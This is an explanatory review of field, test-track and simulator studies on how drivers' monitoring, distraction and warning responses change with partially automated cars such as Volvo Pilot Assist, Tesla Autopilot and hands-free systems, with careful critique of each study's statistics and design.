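Silent failures are so rare on the road that field researchers seldom see one, and they record hands, phones, glances and warnings instead. In four studies, researchers lent partially automated cars to drivers who were mostly new to the technology and looked for changes over four to twelve weeks. The results were mixed. Some Volvo drivers became more distracted with the automation over a month, and Tesla drivers set off more warnings. Dutch drivers' head movements changed little over twelve weeks, and drivers in Utah picked up distractions at about the same rate whether or not the car was steering.

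The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) fitted cameras to the cars used in the Volvo trial by Reagan and colleagues and in the Tesla study that Mueller and colleagues report in *Finding windows of opportunity*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, took part in both analyses. Psychologists at the University of Utah ran the study that the AAA Foundation published. In the longest trial, reported in *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*, Stapel, Happee and colleagues (2022) followed drivers in the Netherlands for a month without automation and up to twelve weeks with it.

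| Study | Cars | Drivers | Driving with the automation | What researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan and colleagues | Volvo S90 (2017) | 29, in three groups | 31.5 hours over four weeks | Activities that occupy the hands, and hands off the wheel |
| Mueller and colleagues | Tesla Model 3 (2020) | 14 | 12,161 miles over four weeks | Warnings, and behaviour just before, during and after them |
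| AAA Foundation | Tesla Model S (2017); Tesla Model 3, Volvo XC90, Nissan Rogue and Cadillac CT6 (2018) | 30 | 124 hours of analysed video over six to eight weeks | Activities, warnings and signs of fatigue, with tests before and after |
| Stapel and colleagues | Tesla Model S, BMW 540i | 10 | 771 trips over up to twelve weeks | Head movements, and when drivers used the automation |

### Phones, food and grooming

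In the Volvo trial, analysts watched video of the driver and noted visual-manual tasks, such as using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling an object. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reported on the first ten drivers. The longer these drivers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) added groups B and C and analysed the same ten drivers again as group A, so group A's results are not an independent replication of the 2021 study.

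The table shows the share of driving time each group spent on these tasks. It covers only limited-access roads, such as motorways, at speeds above 25 mph.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.7% of 1.6 hours | 18.8% of 1.0 hour | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B | 7.4% of 2.4 hours | 24.7% of 0.6 hours | 12.8% | 9.6% |
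| C | 31.8% of 18.0 hours | 33.7% of 7.9 hours | 15.2% | 18.7% |

The share more than tripled in groups A and B, but both rises are based on very little driving. Group B spent about 11 minutes on these tasks in the first fortnight and about 9 minutes in the second. Its share rose because its ten drivers used Pilot Assist for only 36 minutes in total in the second fortnight, less than four minutes each. Group A's comparison is between about 5 minutes and 11 minutes.

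Group B's 9 minutes consist of roughly 26 episodes, since the average one lasted 20 seconds. Their lengths varied widely (standard deviation 56 seconds), so a few long episodes probably account for much of the total. They were almost entirely eating, grooming and similar tasks. These took up 1.1% of the group's time with Pilot Assist at first and 24.0% later, while use of phones and the car's controls fell from 6.7% to 1.3%. One driver eating on a couple of commutes could have noticeably raised the group's figure.

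The statistical estimates are also uncertain. They compare odds, meaning the time spent on a task divided by the time not spent on it. For group B, the data are compatible with the odds rising anywhere from 1.2-fold to almost sixteenfold. For group A, they are compatible with anything from a slight fall to an elevenfold rise, so the increase in all tasks combined was not statistically significant. The clearest change in group A was in driving with both hands off the wheel, which went from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist.

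Much of the rise in Group A's distraction with Pilot Assist could reflect drivers being unusually careful at first, then treating the assisted car much like any other. In the first two weeks, they were distracted about half as often with Pilot Assist as without it. In the next two weeks, the two figures were close, at 18.8% and 16.8%. Group B's drivers, however, ended up more than twice as distracted with Pilot Assist as in manual driving.

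The mix of drivers behind the averages may also have changed. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers tried the system cautiously and then decided against using it. Suppose that a cautious driver does other things 6% of the time and a relaxed driver 25%. If the cautious one accounts for 130 of the group's 144 minutes with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight, and for 2 of its 36 minutes in the second, the group's share rises from about 8% to 24% even though neither driver has changed. We can't distinguish this from real learning using only the pooled percentages for group B.

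Group C used Pilot Assist far more, so its results are much more reliable. These drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start, and any learning must have happened within the first two weeks or not at all. That is less surprising given how many hours they used the system. Over the month, the average driver in group A used Pilot Assist for about 16 minutes and the average driver in group B for 18. The average driver in group C used it for two hours in the first fortnight, and at that pace would have passed group B's monthly total by the third day. If habits grow with hours of use, comparing one fortnight with the next would miss most of the change in group C.

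The 2025 paper also suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may bring on distraction sooner. But group C differed in other ways. A software update in June 2017 kept the automated steering active in more places, including curves, tunnels and exits without lane lines. Another in July 2018 added a picture of two hands, a change of colour from amber to red and more insistent tones to the reminder to hold the wheel. Groups B and C drove after the first update, but only group C drove after the second.

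The researchers also recruited group C on different terms, asking for at least 100 miles of highway driving a week rather than five commutes. Its training stressed the benefits of the automation, and a researcher demonstrated it first. More dependable steering and more favourable training could both encourage drivers to look for something else to do. The stronger reminders should have had the opposite effect, at least by keeping drivers' hands on the wheel. With Pilot Assist on, group C's drivers let go of the wheel for about 4 seconds at a time on average, compared with 11 seconds for group A in its second fortnight. The trial does not separate these influences from differences between the drivers themselves.

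The overhead camera also showed hands rather than gaze, so the third of the time that group C spent on these tasks doesn't measure how long its drivers looked away. Across all their driving, they held a phone 9.0% of the time but manipulated one only 0.5% of the time. A driver holding a phone may still be watching the road, though probably less ready to steer.

In Utah, participants drove borrowed cars with driving automation to work for six to eight weeks. As the weeks passed, they also sent more text messages and handled their smartphones more. Unlike the Volvo trial, this study included days on which participants had to drive without the automation, and the increase appeared on those days too. The AAA Foundation's report therefore suggests that people were growing comfortable with multitasking in a borrowed car, whether or not they were using the automation.

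That is a problem for the view that drivers learn complacency from the automation. If they did, distraction should have grown over the weeks, which it did, and grown faster when the car was steering. The researchers detected no such difference for texting or smartphone use. A table in the report lists a significant difference for all tasks combined (p = 0.03), but that p-value is probably a misprint, because the test statistic beside it, 1.18, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.3 and the text reports no such effect.

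### Which manual driving to compare with

The Utah team told participants not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week. They then picked another day from the same week, with similar weather, when participants could use the automation as they liked. This let them compare three kinds of driving: automated driving, manual driving the participant chose, and manual driving the researchers required. The people who coded the video taped over the status icons on their monitors so that they could judge the driver's behaviour without knowing whether the car was steering.

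Automation looked harmful when compared with the manual driving that participants had chosen. Drivers texted more with it on, did more of all the other tasks combined, and showed more signs of fatigue. The only clear difference from the required manual driving was that drivers listened to the radio more with automation on.

The likely reason is that participants used the automation selectively. They used it less in slow traffic, bad weather and roadworks, so the driving they chose to do manually included more of the difficult stretches, where few people would text anyway.

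Drivers in the Volvo trial always chose when to use Pilot Assist, which weakens every comparison between Pilot Assist and manual driving. Restricting the analysis to faster roads removes some of the difference in driving conditions between the two, but not differences in congestion or rain. This problem affects the changes from one fortnight to the next less, unless the drivers also changed where they used the system.

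However, the results from the required manual days do not prove that automation is harmless. The level of most distracting tasks on those days fell between the other two, which is compatible with a modest effect that 30 drivers were too few to reveal. Combining tasks also obscures differences in danger, because listening to the radio and texting both count as tasks. The participants knew about the cameras and had received much more training than a person who buys such a car.

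As a different safeguard, the Dutch study had participants drive manually for a full month before they could use the automation. Stapel and colleagues measured how widely drivers turned their heads from side to side on highways. The spread during automated driving was about the same as in the baseline month, but smaller than when people chose to drive manually after the automation became available.

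After the baseline month, the spread of drivers' head angles in manual driving rose from 13.5 to 15.7 degrees in the Teslas and from 9.5 to 10.2 degrees in the BMWs. Drivers may have been taking the wheel for manoeuvres such as lane changes, which require more turning of the head. With data from only the later months, the researchers would have mistaken this change in manual driving for evidence that automation reduces looking around. The Utah and Dutch studies used different measures in different countries, and in both the apparent effect of automation shrank when the comparison no longer depended on when drivers chose to use it.

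### How drivers learn the timing of warnings

The strongest evidence of learning in the field comes from the Tesla study, although much of what drivers learned was about the car's warnings. The 2020 Model 3 sensed force on the steering wheel and did not use its cabin camera to supervise drivers on Autopilot. If it detected no force, it silently showed a small icon and a text request to turn the wheel slightly, and flashed a blue light on the central screen. If the driver did not respond within about 15 seconds, a tone sounded and the icon turned red. In the last stage, a continuous tone sounded, then the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

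Mueller and colleagues recorded 3,858 warnings, of which 98% ended at the silent first stage. Per mile driven with Autopilot, these first-stage warnings were 26% more common in the fourth week than in the first, rising from one every 3.8 miles to one every 3.0 miles. Warnings that went beyond the first stage became 64% less common, falling from one about every 240 miles to one about every 670 miles.

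Drivers seem to have learned that the first stage of the warning has no penalty, so they could take their hands off the wheel, wait for the icon, nudge the wheel and let go again. They ended two thirds of the warnings by moving the wheel, including 126 warnings where they used a knee or another part of the body. They ended another 14% by rolling a control on the steering wheel, which the car accepted as a sign of attention. By the fourth week, they took their hands off again about a second sooner after a warning than in the first week.

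According to the paper's abstract, people learned to respond to warnings more quickly, but the measurements are mixed. Drivers with no hands on the wheel did not get faster at putting one back, taking 2.77 seconds in the first week and 2.81 seconds in the fourth. However, first-stage warnings became about 0.4 seconds shorter and far fewer escalated, so drivers did get better at stopping the warning sequence early.

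The fall in escalated warnings is also less certain than the rise in silent ones. The study recorded only 72 escalated warnings, nine of them in the last week, and the data are compatible with a fall of between 23% and 83%. Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one driver had 12 of them. That driver's lockouts suggest that a penalty does not deter everyone immediately, though lockouts across the group fell from nine in the first week to one in the last.

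The analysts looked at behaviour from 10 seconds before each warning to 10 seconds after it. Around first-stage warnings, the time with no hands on the wheel increased by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks, and the time spent on activities unrelated to driving by 9 points. Drivers spent 8 points less of the time looking at the central screen, which shows the speed and the state of the automation, and 9 points more looking down or over their shoulder at phones, passengers and other things in the car. These changes nearly cancel out, so the time they spent looking at the road can have changed only slightly.

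The warnings also briefly drew drivers' eyes away from the road, because drivers turned to the screen to read them. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage warning, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. More frequent silent warnings would therefore make even otherwise attentive drivers look away briefly more often.

The analysts coded only the periods around warnings, which are a small and unusual sample of the driving. Assuming an average speed of 60 mph, 12,161 miles would take about 200 hours. The warnings and the 10 seconds on either side of them add up to about 25 hours at most, or roughly an eighth of that. The car issued warnings when it sensed no force on the wheel, so a driver who held the wheel lightly and stared at a phone for a minute would not have appeared in the data.

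Before about half of the first-stage warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect, so a warning does not always mean that the driver has let go. The share of warnings that began with a hand on the wheel fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth, which is better evidence of a change in behaviour than the number of warnings alone.

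Warnings also increased in Utah among the drivers who received any. Their frequency ranged from about one every half hour to nearly two a minute, and some drivers treated them as a nuisance to be silenced with a little pressure on the wheel. The AAA Foundation interpreted the increase as a sign of more relaxed monitoring. The Tesla results suggest that drivers may instead have learned how little the early warnings mattered. The two explanations can both be true, but they have different implications for safety. A driver who waits for a warning before holding the wheel may still be watching the road. If not, the driver will respond to every warning but be unprepared for a failure that comes without one.

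Drivers can also begin learning about the automation by deliberately testing it. In a four-week study of 120 drivers by Russell and colleagues, which Stapel and colleagues describe, some people ignored requests to hold the wheel during the first week to find out what the car would do. Reaction times to these requests did not change over the four weeks, which agrees with the Tesla measurements. Drivers spent 60% of the observed time on other tasks whether or not the automation was on. The study also found no difference between the two conditions in how much or how long drivers looked away from the road.

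These results make it hard to apply laboratory findings about monitoring to production cars. In the flight simulations of Parasuraman and his colleagues, people had only the automation to learn about. Drivers also learn about the device that checks their attention, and can become skilled at passing its checks. Laboratory sessions without such a device will miss this learning, and a short session with one may end before the driver has worked out its timing. The Tesla drivers' behaviour changed most after the first week.

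### Head movements and response times

Stapel and colleagues found no sign that drivers looked around less as they gained experience. They compared successive three-week periods and detected no change in side-to-side head movement while the automation was on. The spread of up-and-down movement was 0.6 degrees larger in weeks seven to nine than in the first three, but the difference later disappeared.

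This is the longest week-by-week record of the four studies, but it relies on head movement, which was a poor substitute for gaze. The researchers first tried to infer from head position which part of the car or road a driver was looking at. Their classifier was right 69% of the time overall, which they judged too inaccurate to use. They instead used the spread of head angles, which cannot distinguish a driver reading a phone from one checking the speedometer.

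Even a clear change in the spread would have been ambiguous. A driver whose head moves less might be concentrating on the road ahead or daydreaming. Drivers could also start glancing at a phone instead of the screen, as some of the Tesla drivers may have done, without changing how widely they moved their heads. The absence of a trend is therefore weak evidence that monitoring stayed the same.

The sample was also small. The trial began with 20 people in five types of car, but the researchers could recover the state of the automation for only two types, which left ten drivers, one of whom had too little data for the analysis of experience. The eight whose details are known were all men, averaging 49 years old and driving at least 30,000 km a year. The three-week periods may also be too long to show adaptation. If most of it happens over the first few drives, as it did for trust in adaptive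 cruise control in an earlier study, it would fall within the first period.

The Utah team tested drivers' attention more directly, before and after their weeks of commuting. A device on the driver's forearm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver answered by pressing a button against the steering wheel. Driving research suggests that people respond more slowly when driving demands more of their attention, because less is left for the vibration. Each participant drove with and without automation on two interstate highways, one straight and busy and the other winding through mountains.

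Drivers responded more slowly with the automation on, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. On the straight road, the automation added 45 milliseconds to response times at the first test (476 against 431) and 20 milliseconds at the second (439 against 419). On the winding road, it added 48 milliseconds and then 45. The AAA Foundation's report concludes that people paid more attention to the driving with automation than without, and that this extra attention declined with practice on the easier, straight road.

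This is the only result in the Utah data where experience affected automated and manual driving differently. It fits the idea that people watch a new system closely and then relax where it works well. Group A in the Volvo trial also started carefully. But after six weeks or more, responses were still slower with automation than without it. By the researchers' interpretation of the task, this means drivers were still paying at least as much attention to the road and the car as when they steered.

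That reading is open to doubt, because a slow response shows that the driver was occupied or less alert, but not that the driver was watching the road. Someone thinking about work could also be slow to notice a vibration. The team recorded brain activity to examine workload and visual engagement, and found no difference between automated and manual driving and no change with practice. A researcher was in the car, so the tests could not show what people did when alone.

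The statistical evidence for the change is probably weaker than it appears. The analysis used about 56,000 responses and let drivers differ in their overall response speed, but it assumed that the change was the same for every driver. With only 30 drivers, a few who improved a lot under automation could make the average change look more certain than it was.

In these studies, how much drivers used the automation was a poor guide to their attention. Drivers in Utah had it on for more than 70% of their highway commuting throughout the study. In the Netherlands, Tesla drivers used both speed and steering control for 63% of their highway time and BMW drivers for 57%, with no sustained increase over twelve weeks. The Volvo groups used their systems less in the second fortnight. If these drivers came to trust the automation more, as drivers do in simulator experiments, that did not lead them to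 switch it on more often.

### Different systems and cameras

Differences between the cars may explain some of the disagreement. The Tesla in the Dutch trial let drivers take their hands off for 15 seconds, and after three violations it withdrew steering support for the rest of the drive. The BMW allowed 25 seconds, and Stapel and colleagues describe no such penalty for it. Because the two cars gave drivers different amounts of time before a reminder and different reasons to heed it, drivers equally inclined to look away would form different habits and receive very different numbers of warnings.

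Systems also differ in how they respond to the driver's steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver makes small corrections within the lane, while GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop steering. Drivers who have to reactivate the system after each correction have some reason to leave the wheel alone. The article draws on an online survey of 1,260 regular users, which can suggest how people adapt to each design but cannot show where they looked.

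We have the least evidence about the systems that now matter most for the San Antonio case, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel and use a camera to track their eyes. Gershon describes one such system, Super Cruise, as working only on mapped limited-access highways and continuously monitoring the driver's visual attention. In the Utah study, only the Cadillac warned drivers when they looked away from the road, and just one of the 30 participants drove it, so the results are almost entirely about cars that checked for force on the steering wheel.

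Drivers may learn to avoid warnings from a camera just as they learned to avoid them from a wheel sensor. Even a momentary glance at the road reset the San Antonio car's warning timer, so a driver could look away for most of a minute without setting off a warning. Field research is needed to find out whether ordinary drivers discover this. A camera's warnings are harder to avoid in one respect, because a driver can nudge a steering wheel while reading a message but must at least look up if the system tracks the eyes.

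Research on driver-monitoring cameras has so far dealt more with whether people accept them than with how they affect attention over time. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 owners of cars with a camera that can monitor the driver even when the automation is off. Eighty-seven percent said they had it on for most or all of their drives. This high use is encouraging, but owners who leave the monitoring on may still learn how long they can look away.

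Drivers are quickly gaining experience with hands-free systems. Ford says the distance driven with BlueCruise rose by 88% in 2025, according to Autoblog's *Hands-Free Driving Is Surging*. Part of any such rise comes from newly sold cars, so it does not mean that each owner is using the system more.

### Experienced users and owners

Lending drivers a car for a month or two shows only how they behave early on. To learn about later behaviour, Dunn and colleagues at Virginia Tech compared two naturalistic studies, one of newer users and one of more experienced users. According to the AAA Foundation's report, the studies gave contrasting results, which led Dunn and colleagues to propose that drivers' willingness to do other things at the wheel develops in phases.

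This comparison covers a longer span of experience than any of the four trials, but it compares different drivers rather than the same drivers over time. Long-term users are partly a group selected for liking the system, since a driver who found it unnerving will have given it up or never bought it. The cars also had a mix of Level 1 and Level 2 systems. The difference is therefore consistent with the learning view, but it doesn't show that any individual driver became more distracted. According to the AAA Foundation's report, nobody had demonstrated the proposed phases within a single study.

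Studies of glances give another reason to be cautious about averages. The AAA Foundation's report cites a 2019 naturalistic study of partial automation by Gaspar and Carney as finding that drivers took longer glances away from the road. The 120 drivers in the study by Russell and colleagues did not take longer glances. The findings can differ because the studies involved different cars and drivers, and because a few very long glances may barely change an average even though they matter a great deal for safety.

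Very few researchers have recorded the same drivers for longer than three months. Morando and colleagues observed 17 people over ten months of manual and automated driving. As Stapel and colleagues summarise it, drivers spent about three percentage points less of their time looking at the centre of the road with the automation on, but their individual glances at the road were longer. The study compares automated and manual driving over a much longer period than the usual month, but it does not establish whether attention was worse in the tenth month than in the first.

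Long experience may also make drivers more cautious. According to Stapel and colleagues, a 2012 study by Larsson found that drivers using adaptive cruise control kept refining their awareness of the system's limits over the first ten months. An owner could therefore come to look away more on an open motorway and less where the car has made mistakes. An average over all their driving might show no change because the two could cancel out.

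In interviews and surveys, owners describe habits that a short trial in a research car is unlikely to capture. Reagan and colleagues note that some Tesla owners told interviewers they had defeated the steering sensor to stop the reminders. Participants who have borrowed a car full of cameras have less opportunity to do this and more reason to behave. Mueller and colleagues cite a survey in which other regular users found the early reminders only mildly annoying but strongly disliked lockouts. That matches the behavior of the Tesla drivers, who in their first month put up with more silent warnings and avoided the ones with consequences.

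Owners who volunteer for interviews may have unusually strong opinions or unusual habits, so interviews with them cannot give a reliable estimate of how common these are. Recordings of owners in their own cars would be better evidence. Mueller and colleagues say that researchers at MIT were observing Tesla owners in this way over extended periods. Until those results are available, Mueller's team cannot tell whether the behaviour they saw in the fourth week had settled or was still changing.

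## Do drivers respond in simulators as they do in real cars?

Most laboratory experiments on monitoring differ from everyday use in two ways at once: they are short, and they put people in a simulator. If owners after a year behave differently from students in a 40-minute simulated drive, either difference could be the reason. The gap between the two has two parts:

owners after a year − simulator session = (first real drive − simulator session) + (owners after a year − first real drive)

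The first bracket is the effect of the setting and the second is the effect of time. Suppose drivers look away from the road 20% of the time in a simulator, 15% on their first real drive with the same automation, and 20% after a year. The simulator result would match their behaviour after a year only because the two effects, each five percentage points, cancelled out. To measure the effect of the setting alone, researchers have to compare simulator sessions with real drives of similar length, using drivers with similar experience.

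### Absolute and relative validity

A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it produces the same values as a real car. It has relative validity if it ranks experimental conditions in the same order as a real car, even if the values differ. According to Pipkorn's doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Chalmers University of Technology, Sweden, 2022), simulators have shown relative validity but have generally lacked absolute validity.

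Suppose drivers in a real car look away from the road 12% of the time when driving manually, 16% with automation, and 20% with automation and a phone within reach. In a simulator, the figures are 20%, 32% and 44%. The order is the same, so the simulator has relative validity, but every value is too high. A researcher using it would correctly predict that automation makes drivers look away more, but would put the increase at 12 percentage points instead of four.

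A simulator and a real car can also rank conditions in the same order by chance. Simulator results unrelated to real driving would match the real order of two conditions half the time, and of three conditions one time in six. Many experiments compare only two conditions, manual and automated driving, so relative validity needs support from several comparisons.

A simulator can be valid for one measure and not for another because, as Pipkorn points out, it has to reproduce the cues on which the behaviour being measured depends. Drivers need visual cues to tell whether a car ahead is moving, and they use the motion of their own car to guide their steering and braking. Many simulators imitate that motion poorly or leave it out. Findings about where drivers look should therefore transfer to the road better than findings about how hard they steer.

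Few researchers have run the same test in both settings. In one such comparison, by Eriksson and colleagues, drivers took 1.4 seconds longer on average to take over in a simulator than on the road (cited in Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022, *Automation Aftereffects*). A car at 70 mph covers about 44 metres in that time, so a carmaker relying on the simulator's figure would overestimate how much warning drivers need.

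### A road-work zone after automated driving

In several simulator experiments, drivers who had just taken back control from automation reacted later to an obstacle, and steered or braked harder, than people who had been driving all along. Pipkorn and colleagues tested for this effect in a real car. Seventeen Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, followed a robot-controlled car around a test track at up to 70 km/h. While the participants played a game on a tablet, a second driver steered from the back seat to imitate a Level 3 system for slow traffic.

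After 4.5 or 14 minutes of automated driving, the car signaled the participant to take over. Five to seven seconds later, the car ahead moved aside to reveal a road-work zone of twelve cones, which the participant had to steer between. Each participant did this after both the short and the long period of automation, and also while driving manually.

Nobody crashed, and the delay found in simulators did not appear. Participants started steering 3.4 seconds before reaching the cones when the automated period was short and 3.2 seconds before when it was long, compared with 3.0 seconds in manual driving. They handled the car slightly more roughly after automation, with a top speed about 3 km/h higher and average peak accelerations 15% to 38% higher. In two earlier simulator experiments, accelerations after automation were 1.7 times as high as in manual driving in one and two to three times as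 high in the other, although the researchers calculated them in different ways.

Pipkorn and colleagues think simulators probably exaggerate the impairment, but the timing of the takeover request also differed. In the earlier simulator experiments, the obstacle came into view at the moment of the request. On the test track, drivers had several seconds to prepare before they could see the cones, and they needed only 3.2 seconds on average to switch the automation off.

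This difference could produce a delay even in a perfect simulator. Suppose a driver needs three seconds to take over and one second to react to an obstacle. If the takeover request comes just as the obstacle appears, the driver starts steering after four seconds, three seconds later than someone already driving. If the request comes five seconds before the obstacle, both drivers start steering one second after they see it.

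Practice may also have hidden an impairment. The manual test always came first, and participants had already driven through the cones at least twice before being tested on them after automation. With only 17 people, the experiment is better evidence against a large impairment in this situation than against a small one.

The length of the automated period mainly affected the takeover itself, which took 3.5 seconds after the long period and 2.9 seconds after the short one. Participants had to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds to switch off the automation. After the long period, four of them released the buttons too early, but nobody did after the short one. Without those four, the average after the long period was 3.1 seconds, so most of the difference came from an unfamiliar control rather than tiredness. An owner would probably master the buttons within days. The two periods also differed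 in length by less than ten minutes. Two simulator experiments that found worse driving after longer automation used larger differences, one comparing 10 minutes with an hour and the other 25 minutes with 50.

### Looking at an obstacle without acting

Drivers in the road-work test knew they had to act because the car alerted them, but drivers of a Level 2 car may get no such alert. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments on this situation, with 106 drivers. The crashes in Sweden happened in two of these experiments, where 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit a dummy car or a rubbish bag while looking at it. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented these crashes.

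Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video to time the reactions of the same 76 drivers. The obstacle first became visible about 11 seconds before their car reached it, but the car ahead then hid it until about three seconds before. Drivers typically showed surprise seven or eight seconds before reaching the obstacle, but did not start steering until the last two seconds. Those who crashed generally reacted later at each step. About a third of them never put their hands on the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked.

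More than 90% of participants were looking at the road for most of those final seconds, so a camera that tracked their eyes would have rated most of the drivers who crashed as attentive. Checking for hands on the wheel would have been no better a guide, because drivers who had to keep their hands there crashed about as often (nine of 30, or 30%) as the others (12 of 46, or 26%).

The drivers' explanations suggest that they misunderstood what the car would do. Of the 21 who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act. All 21 were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the automation to handle the obstacle, while none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. The link between trust and crashing may be weaker than these figures imply, because the researchers asked about trust only after the event. Drivers who had just hit a dummy car may have reported high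 trust to explain why they did nothing.

Where drivers had looked during the preceding half hour was more informative than where they looked at the end. An earlier analysis by Tivesten and colleagues found a higher risk of crashing among drivers who looked at the road little, fixed their gaze on its centre unusually often, or responded slowly to reminders. Of those who crashed, 70% had looked at the road little. How well this pattern would identify risky drivers depends on how common it was among those who avoided the obstacle. The higher risk among drivers who often fixed their gaze on the centre of the road suggests that more time looking at the road is not always better monitoring.

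Drivers respond late to unannounced hazards in simulators as well as in real cars. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began their first relevant manoeuvre later with Level 2 automation than in manual driving, and had less time left before a collision. The test-track experiments do not show how much of their drivers' delay came from automation, because all 76 drivers were using it.

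The 28% crash rate is not a forecast for owners. The obstacle was unusually hard to deal with, and it was harmless. According to Pipkorn's thesis, the participants were all Volvo employees, who may trust a Volvo more than other people do. But they were driving a real, moving car, so the crashes can't be dismissed as a product of a simulator.

### Takeover requests with a hidden driver

L3Pilot, the European project on Level 3 systems, also funded tests in which the car warned drivers before a similar obstacle appeared. A hidden driver imitated the automation, and the request to take over came either 18 or 9 seconds before the car would have reached the obstacle. Nobody crashed after receiving a request. If the obstacle again came into full view about three seconds before impact, even the 9-second request gave drivers about six seconds to prepare before they saw it.

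The fall from 28% to zero is large enough to matter, even though the figures come from separate experiments with different kinds of automation. Pipkorn concludes that a clear, timely request makes drivers understand that they are responsible for acting. The contrast suggests how much tests with announced limits can overestimate drivers' readiness for silent failures, even in a real car.

Pipkorn and colleagues also tested drivers in a hidden-driver car on public roads, without staging a hazard. All participants responded to the takeover requests. But for up to 15 seconds afterwards, while already responsible for the car, they looked at the road less than they did in manual driving, glancing instead at the instruments and elsewhere.

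Simulator studies in which drivers first looked back at the road within two seconds of a request seem to conflict with this mostly because they measured the first glance, not the share of time spent looking at the road. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers whose car handed back control because they had been looking away spent only 58% of the time looking at the road centre five to ten seconds later, and 80% after 15 to 20 seconds. By this measure, both the simulator and the public-road results suggest that attention takes about 15 seconds to recover.

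An experiment that uses a hidden driver in a real car still has some artificial features. Participants in the road-work test knew that a safety driver was behind them, which may have given them reassurance that an owner alone in a car would not have.

### Comparing simulator and road studies

Single experiments differ in so many details that it is hard to isolate the effect of the setting. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies that compared manual driving with Level 2 automation, 19 on the road and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. They expressed the results as standardised mean changes, the differences between the two conditions divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much results vary). By convention, 0.2 is a small change, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

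In the table, positive numbers mean more workload, more looking away or more other activities with automation. Vasta and Biondi use the opposite sign.

| Outcome | Road samples | Simulator samples | Average change (95% confidence interval) | Difference between settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 13 | 13 | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.08) | None detected (p = 0.28) |
| Looking away from areas relevant to driving | 6 | 11 | 0.51 (0.29 to 0.73) | None detected (p = 0.13) |
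| Activities unrelated to driving | 7 | 3 | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) | 0.76 in simulators, 0.11 on the road (p < 0.001) |

Some road studies found higher workload with automation and others found lower. The same was true of simulator studies, so the setting does not explain the mixed findings. How researchers measured workload mattered more. People reported clearly less workload with automation when they had another task to do both with and without it (a change of 0.58), but no detectable difference when they had no other task (0.06).

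On average, drivers in these studies looked away more with automation, as laboratory experiments predict. A statistical test did not detect a difference between simulators and real roads, but with only six road samples it could easily have missed a moderate one. By a standard calculation from the published figures, about two thirds of the variation between gaze results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The setting probably doesn't explain most of those differences, because studies that found no change in gaze come from both roads and simulators.

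Agreement in standardised changes is also not evidence of absolute validity. Suppose automation increases the share of time drivers look away by four percentage points on the road, where the standard deviation is eight points, and by 12 points in a simulator, where the standard deviation is 24. Both standardised changes are 0.5, even though the increase in the simulator is three times as large. The meta-analysis can therefore show whether simulators and roads agree on the direction and relative strength of an effect, but not whether a simulator gives the right number of seconds or percentage points.

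The setting made a detectable difference only for other activities. Automation had a large effect in simulators, whereas the effect on the road was small and compatible with zero. Simulators may therefore exaggerate how much automation leads people to do other things, but there were only three simulator samples, and their results differed greatly. Less precise studies also tended to report larger effects, which Vasta and Biondi take as a sign that researchers had not published some results that showed no difference.

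This comparison also mixes the effect of setting with the effect of time. Five of the seven road samples come from studies that lasted between four weeks and about a year, whereas the simulator sessions lasted a few hours at most. If drivers became much more distracted by automation over the months, and the setting made no difference, the road effect (0.11) should have been larger than the simulator effect (0.76). Its small size suggests that simulators overstate the effect of automation on other activities, that distraction grows little with time, or both.

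Simulators may also exaggerate how much more people use their phones when automation is on than they would in their own cars. People who already use their phones while driving manually have less room to increase their use with automation. In a simulator, they may leave their phones alone during manual driving because steering an unfamiliar vehicle takes effort, which leaves more room for an increase.

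### Heart rate, brain activity and reaction times

Some researchers have recorded physiological signals during single drives in real cars to find out whether automation changes how alert or occupied drivers are. Among the studies that Vasta and Biondi list, Lohani and colleagues measured heart rate and its beat-to-beat variation in 71 drivers over about 80 minutes and found no difference between manual driving and driving with Level 2 automation. McDonnell and colleagues found no difference in brain-wave activity. Small simulator studies likewise found no difference in heart rate or blood flow in the brain.

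This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because neither setting would show a difference if automation did not affect the signal or if the signal was too crude to register a change. The road evidence also comes from fewer people than the number of papers suggests, since three of the listed papers appear to describe the same 71 drivers, judging by the participants' numbers, sex and average ages.

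The brain's response to an unexpected sound is a more useful comparison because it did change with automation. Researchers play a series of identical tones with an occasional odd one, and a larger response to the odd tone indicates that the driver has more attention to spare. The response was larger in manual driving than with automation in both a simulator study of 20 drivers and a road study of 30. Drivers using automation therefore seem to have been less responsive to their surroundings in both settings, even though automation should have freed some of their attention by steering for them. This agreement between simulator and road is consistent with relative validity, but two small studies are not enough to establish it.

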